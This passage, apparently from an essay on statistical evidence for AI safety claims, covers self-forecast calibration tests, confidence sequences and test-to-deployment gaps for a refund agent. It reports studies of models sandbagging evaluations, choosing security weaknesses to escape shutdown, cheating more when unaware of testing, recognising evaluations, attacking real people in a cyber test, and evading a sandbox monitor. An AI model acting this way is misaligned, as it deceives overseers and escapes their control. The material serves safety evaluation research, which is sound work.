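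A forecast of no harm is much weaker evidence. Its value depends on how likely a harmful model would be to give the same answer, a point that Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes about safety tests in general. Let q₁ be the probability that the question produces a warning from a harmful model, and q₀ the probability that it produces one from a safe model. If there is no warning, the odds that the model is harmful change by a factor of

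(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

Suppose a harmful model would give a warning 30% of the time and a safe one 5% of the time. The absence of a warning then multiplies the odds that the model is harmful by a factor of 0.70/0.95 = 0.74. A developer who started with a 50% suspicion would lower it only to 42%. If both models would always forecast 0%, the factor is 1 and the forecast provides no evidence about which model the developer has. This was roughly the case for the forbidden tools in Blandfort and Pawar's study, where every model forecast 0%, whatever it went on to do.

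Kaur recommends estimating q₁ with a positive control, which is a model known to have the dangerous property. For self-forecasts, the developer could train a copy of the model to misbehave in a situation that is safe to stage, then check whether the copy's forecasts reveal the misbehaviour. But forecasts might reveal deliberately trained misbehaviour more often than misbehaviour learned by accident.

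Forecasts may also describe AI agents in general, which would explain why Blandfort and Pawar's generic-agent control did at least as well as the self-forecasts. The developer would then learn how a typical model behaves but miss what is unusual about this one. Developers cannot correct the error by observing outcomes in situations that nobody can stage, and good calibration in staged situations does not guarantee good calibration elsewhere.

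A model's stated judgement about a situation can differ from its conduct in that situation. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Results were similar for models from other companies. The question was about the attack's consequences, so the model might still have correctly predicted that it would attack. But a developer who asked only whether the attack would be harmful could easily have misjudged what the model would do.

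### Early warning from failed forecasts

If a model's behaviour stops matching its forecasts, the developer learns that something has changed or that the original tests missed something. This fits the view of Feakins and colleagues that a safety case should continue throughout a system's life. The developer could record failed forecasts in a hazard log, a running list that engineers in other industries keep of dangers and what has been done about them.

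Forecasts can also reveal problems that the overall error rate does not show. Suppose improper refunds stay at 1% of all requests but move from requests with a forecast of 20% to requests with a forecast of 0.1%. The agent is now making its errors on requests that the shop does not send to employees.

The warning has a price, because the test needs some harmful outcomes before it can raise an alarm. If the model forecasts a harmful rate of 0.1% and the true rate is 1%, the best bet multiplies the capital by 10 for each harmful outcome and by 0.99/0.999 = 0.991 for each harmless one. The growth rate is

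0.01 × ln 10 + 0.99 × ln 0.991 = 0.0141,

so the capital reaches 20 after about 213 trials, which would include about two harmful outcomes. Two within the first 179 trials are enough, or three within the first 435, and the test raises an alarm by the 435th trial more than 80% of the time.

A shop can afford the two or three improper refunds that it takes to trigger a warning, but a warning that came after a successful attack on a hospital's computers would be too late. The developer can partly avoid this problem by asking the model to forecast attempts that other safeguards would block. If the model forecasts attempts in 2% of cases and makes them in 20%, the test's capital reaches 20 after about ten trials, and nobody has to be harmed. This works only if the safeguards block the attempts and record them.

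### The risks of a model knowing its limits

An AI model that can predict which tasks it will complete can use those predictions against its developers. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* uses simple mathematical models to examine three ways this could happen.

One is acquiring resources. Suppose an agent can complete half the contracts it is offered, and it earns 1 for each success and loses 1 for each failure. An agent with perfect self-knowledge accepts only the contracts it can complete, and earns 0.5 per contract offered. GPT-4.1 was so overconfident that it would have accepted every contract and made no profit. With a cutoff that corrected for its overconfidence, it would have earned about 0.1 per contract.

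Another is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. Suppose a model targets a score of 50% to stay below a regulatory threshold, and predicts it can solve 90% of the questions but can solve only 60%. It tries to answer correctly 56% of the time (50/90) and scores 33%. A calibrated model would score 50%. In the post's simulation, Claude Opus 4 aimed for GPT-4.1's score but did worse than much weaker models, which would have looked suspicious. The Claude models seemed to be getting better at hitting a target, while the GPT and Llama models showed no trend. All of these models are now out of date.

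The last is escaping control. Suppose a model can exploit one in ten of the security weaknesses it finds, and any failed attempt leads to its shutdown. If it picks weaknesses at random, it escapes 10% of the time. If it instead attempts half of the weaknesses it can exploit and only a tenth of the others, its chance of escape rises to

(0.1 × 0.5)/(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 36%.

Many models did about twice as well as chance when the researchers used programming problems as a stand-in for security weaknesses. This result is only a rough guide to the real risk, because writing code that evades a monitor is a different skill.

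The ability to distinguish between cases that makes referral useful to the shop would also help a hostile model choose its attacks. A developer can reduce this problem by correcting the forecasts outside the model. For example, if the shop's records show that an event usually happens about 12% of the time when the model forecasts 5%, the shop can apply that correction without telling the model. An outside predictor avoids more of the problem, because the agent doesn't have to learn anything about itself. A developer who trains a model to predict its own behaviour should repeat any tests meant to show that it cannot scheme or cause serious harm.

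### Proving that harm is rare

Low capital in a calibration test may only mean that the tester has too little data, so a safety case cannot rely on it. The tester has to make the null hypothesis that the system is unsafe instead, and reject it. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) does this for automatic control systems, with the null hypothesis that the probability of failure is at least some limit.

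Let p₀ be the highest rate of harmful outcomes the developer would accept. The null hypothesis is that the true rate is at least p₀, and the tester bets on a lower rate q. Each harmful outcome multiplies the tester's capital by q/p₀, and each harmless one multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p₀). The expected multiplier is 1 if the true rate is exactly p₀, and below 1 if the true rate is higher, because harmful outcomes shrink the capital and are then more frequent.

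The boldest bet is q = 0, under which every harmless outcome multiplies the capital by 1/(1 − p₀). For p₀ = 1 in 10,000, the capital reaches 20 after

ln 20 / −ln(1 − 0.0001) = 29,956

harmless trials in a row. Kaur gets the same number from the probability that a system with this rate would produce no harm at all. The number is 2,995 for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 299 for a rate of 1 in 100. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts. A developer who wants a 1% risk of wrongly approving the system, instead of 5%, needs about 46,000 harmless trials to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

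With this bet, one harmful outcome reduces the capital to zero. A system with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, would complete all 29,956 trials without one only 22% of the time. The tester can instead bet on half the permitted rate, so that a harmful outcome only halves the capital. A system with no harmful outcomes then needs about 60,000 trials to pass, and each harmful outcome adds about 14,000 more. For a system with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, the test will take about 195,000 trials.

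### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives a limit on the harmful rate instead of a yes or no answer. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of recent statistical methods, describes it as an interval that is valid at every sample size at once. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has its stated reliability only if the sample size is fixed in advance. With a 95% confidence sequence, the chance that the interval ever excludes the true rate is at most 5%, however often the tester checks the results.

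To build one, the tester runs the reversed test for every possible value of p₀ at the same time, and rules out each value whose capital has reached 20. Only one of these tests has the true rate as its p₀, and that test has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If each test bets on half its own p₀, the upper limit on a small rate after n trials with k harmful outcomes is approximately

(6 + 1.4k)/n.

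This invented record shows how the limit for the refund agent might change:

| Requests checked | Improper refunds | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.60% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.20% |
| 8,000 | 1 | 0.09% |
| 20,000 | 2 | 0.04% |

After 8,000 requests, the shop could support its claim that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. It could also keep checking and later quote a limit below 1 in 1,000, without planning either sample size in advance. The limit applies to the average rate, even if the rate varies during the run, because each bet stays the same throughout. This follows from the argument used earlier to compare two forecasters.

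The same method can show that forecasts are nearly calibrated. Suppose an agent often forecasts a 90% chance of success, and the developer wants to show that the true rate is within three percentage points of that. The tester has to reject both the null hypothesis that the rate is at least 93% and the null hypothesis that it is at most 87%. If the true rate is 90%, the slower of the two tests takes about 700 tasks. With a margin of one point, it would take about 5,700. These counts are for a single forecast value, so showing that each of ten different values is accurate would take ten times as many tasks.

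All these calculations assume independent trials. If a test contains groups of ten similar prompts and the correlation within each group is 0.1, a common approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 to get the effective sample size. The test would then need about 57,000 harmless trials instead of 30,000. In a red-teaming campaign, an expert tries to provoke harmful behaviour and adapts each attempt to the last reply. Kaur's analysis counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it uses.

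### From the test to real use

Suppose the shop tests its agent on 30,000 requests written in English, finds no improper refunds, and then opens the service to customers who write in other languages. The test result does not limit the error rate on the new requests. Kaur makes the general point that, without an assumption linking the two sets of requests, a perfect test result is compatible with almost any rate of harmful behaviour in use.

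A safety case could assume that no kind of request is more than ten times as common in use as in the test. The harmful rate in use can then be at most ten times the rate in the test, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 1,000. This assumption is hard to justify for many existing tests. When Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user requests, the average similarity was 0.18 within the test sets but 0.06 between them and the real requests. The test prompts might still resemble those of real attackers, but Kaur had no data to check this.

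The number of requests matters too. At a million requests a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 allows 100 harmful outcomes every day. The people responsible for the system must decide whether to accept this residual risk. Under the principle that Feakins and colleagues describe from British safety law, they should reduce it until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

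A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's pre-release testing, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model did not necessarily behave differently in those cases, but a developer cannot assume that it took the tests for ordinary use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors, calls for evaluations that work even when a model can tell that it is being tested.

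*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses "evaluation invariance" to mean that a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activations in its automated behavioural audits and judged that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. But cheema found almost no information in Anthropic's report about how large the influence was or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

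A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was a benchmark of agent behaviour. The earlier Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. peralice calls the results tentative, and chose this line because it had made the most difference in earlier experiments.

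If Fable 5.2 forecast a 7% chance of cheating and the developer tested it only with the line in place, it would pass a calibration test. In use, without the line, the true rate might be 34%, and a tester who kept checking would detect the error after about ten tasks. But a model that correctly forecast 34% for ordinary use would fail the original test, because it would cheat less with the line in place. The developer might then retrain it to forecast 7%, which would be wrong in use.

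More tests of the same kind do not solve this problem. Kaur points out that if a model follows one strategy whenever it suspects a test, all the results depend on that strategy, and 30,000 harmless trials may reveal nothing about its behaviour at other times. A better method is to use real requests. After the agent has handled a random sample of them, the developer can ask a fresh copy of the model to forecast what the agent did in each case, then check the forecasts against the agent's actions. The copy may guess that the question is part of a test, but this cannot affect actions the agent has already taken. The sample also reflects the mix of requests the agent receives in use, though the developer needs the users' permission to read them.

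This method requires an accurate record of what the agent did. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in one of these tests, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox (a restricted computing environment) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped undetected 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If a monitor missed 45% of harmful actions in ordinary use, a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the detected rate would allow a true rate of 1.8 in 10,000.

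### Claims that the evidence can support

For the refund agent, tested self-forecasts could support claims like these:

| Claim | Conditions |
|---|---|
| When the forecast is 1% or less, at most 1 request in 1,000 ends in an improper refund. | The shop tests a random sample of real requests with the same model, instructions and cutoff that it uses, and grading errors are much rarer than 1 in 1,000. |
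| When the model forecasts a 90% chance of completing a task, it succeeds 87% to 93% of the time. | The tester has several hundred independent outcomes at this forecast, and the mix of tasks stays the same. |
| Sending the riskiest 5% of requests to employees prevents most improper refunds. | The shop has measured how many of these refunds are in the 5% and how many the employees catch. |
| If the rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, staff will probably know within about 400 requests. | Staff learn the outcomes quickly, a few improper refunds are tolerable, and someone can stop the agent. |
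| A situation in which the model forecasts serious harm deserves a realistic test. | The forecasts rank situations better than chance. They don't have to be calibrated. |

None of these claims requires the model to have privileged access to its own behaviour. A developer who wants to claim that the model's forecasts are better than an outsider's needs the separate comparison described earlier, on the same requests. The first four claims apply only to the version of the model the shop tested. After an update, the shop should send more requests to employees until it has enough new results to support the claims again.
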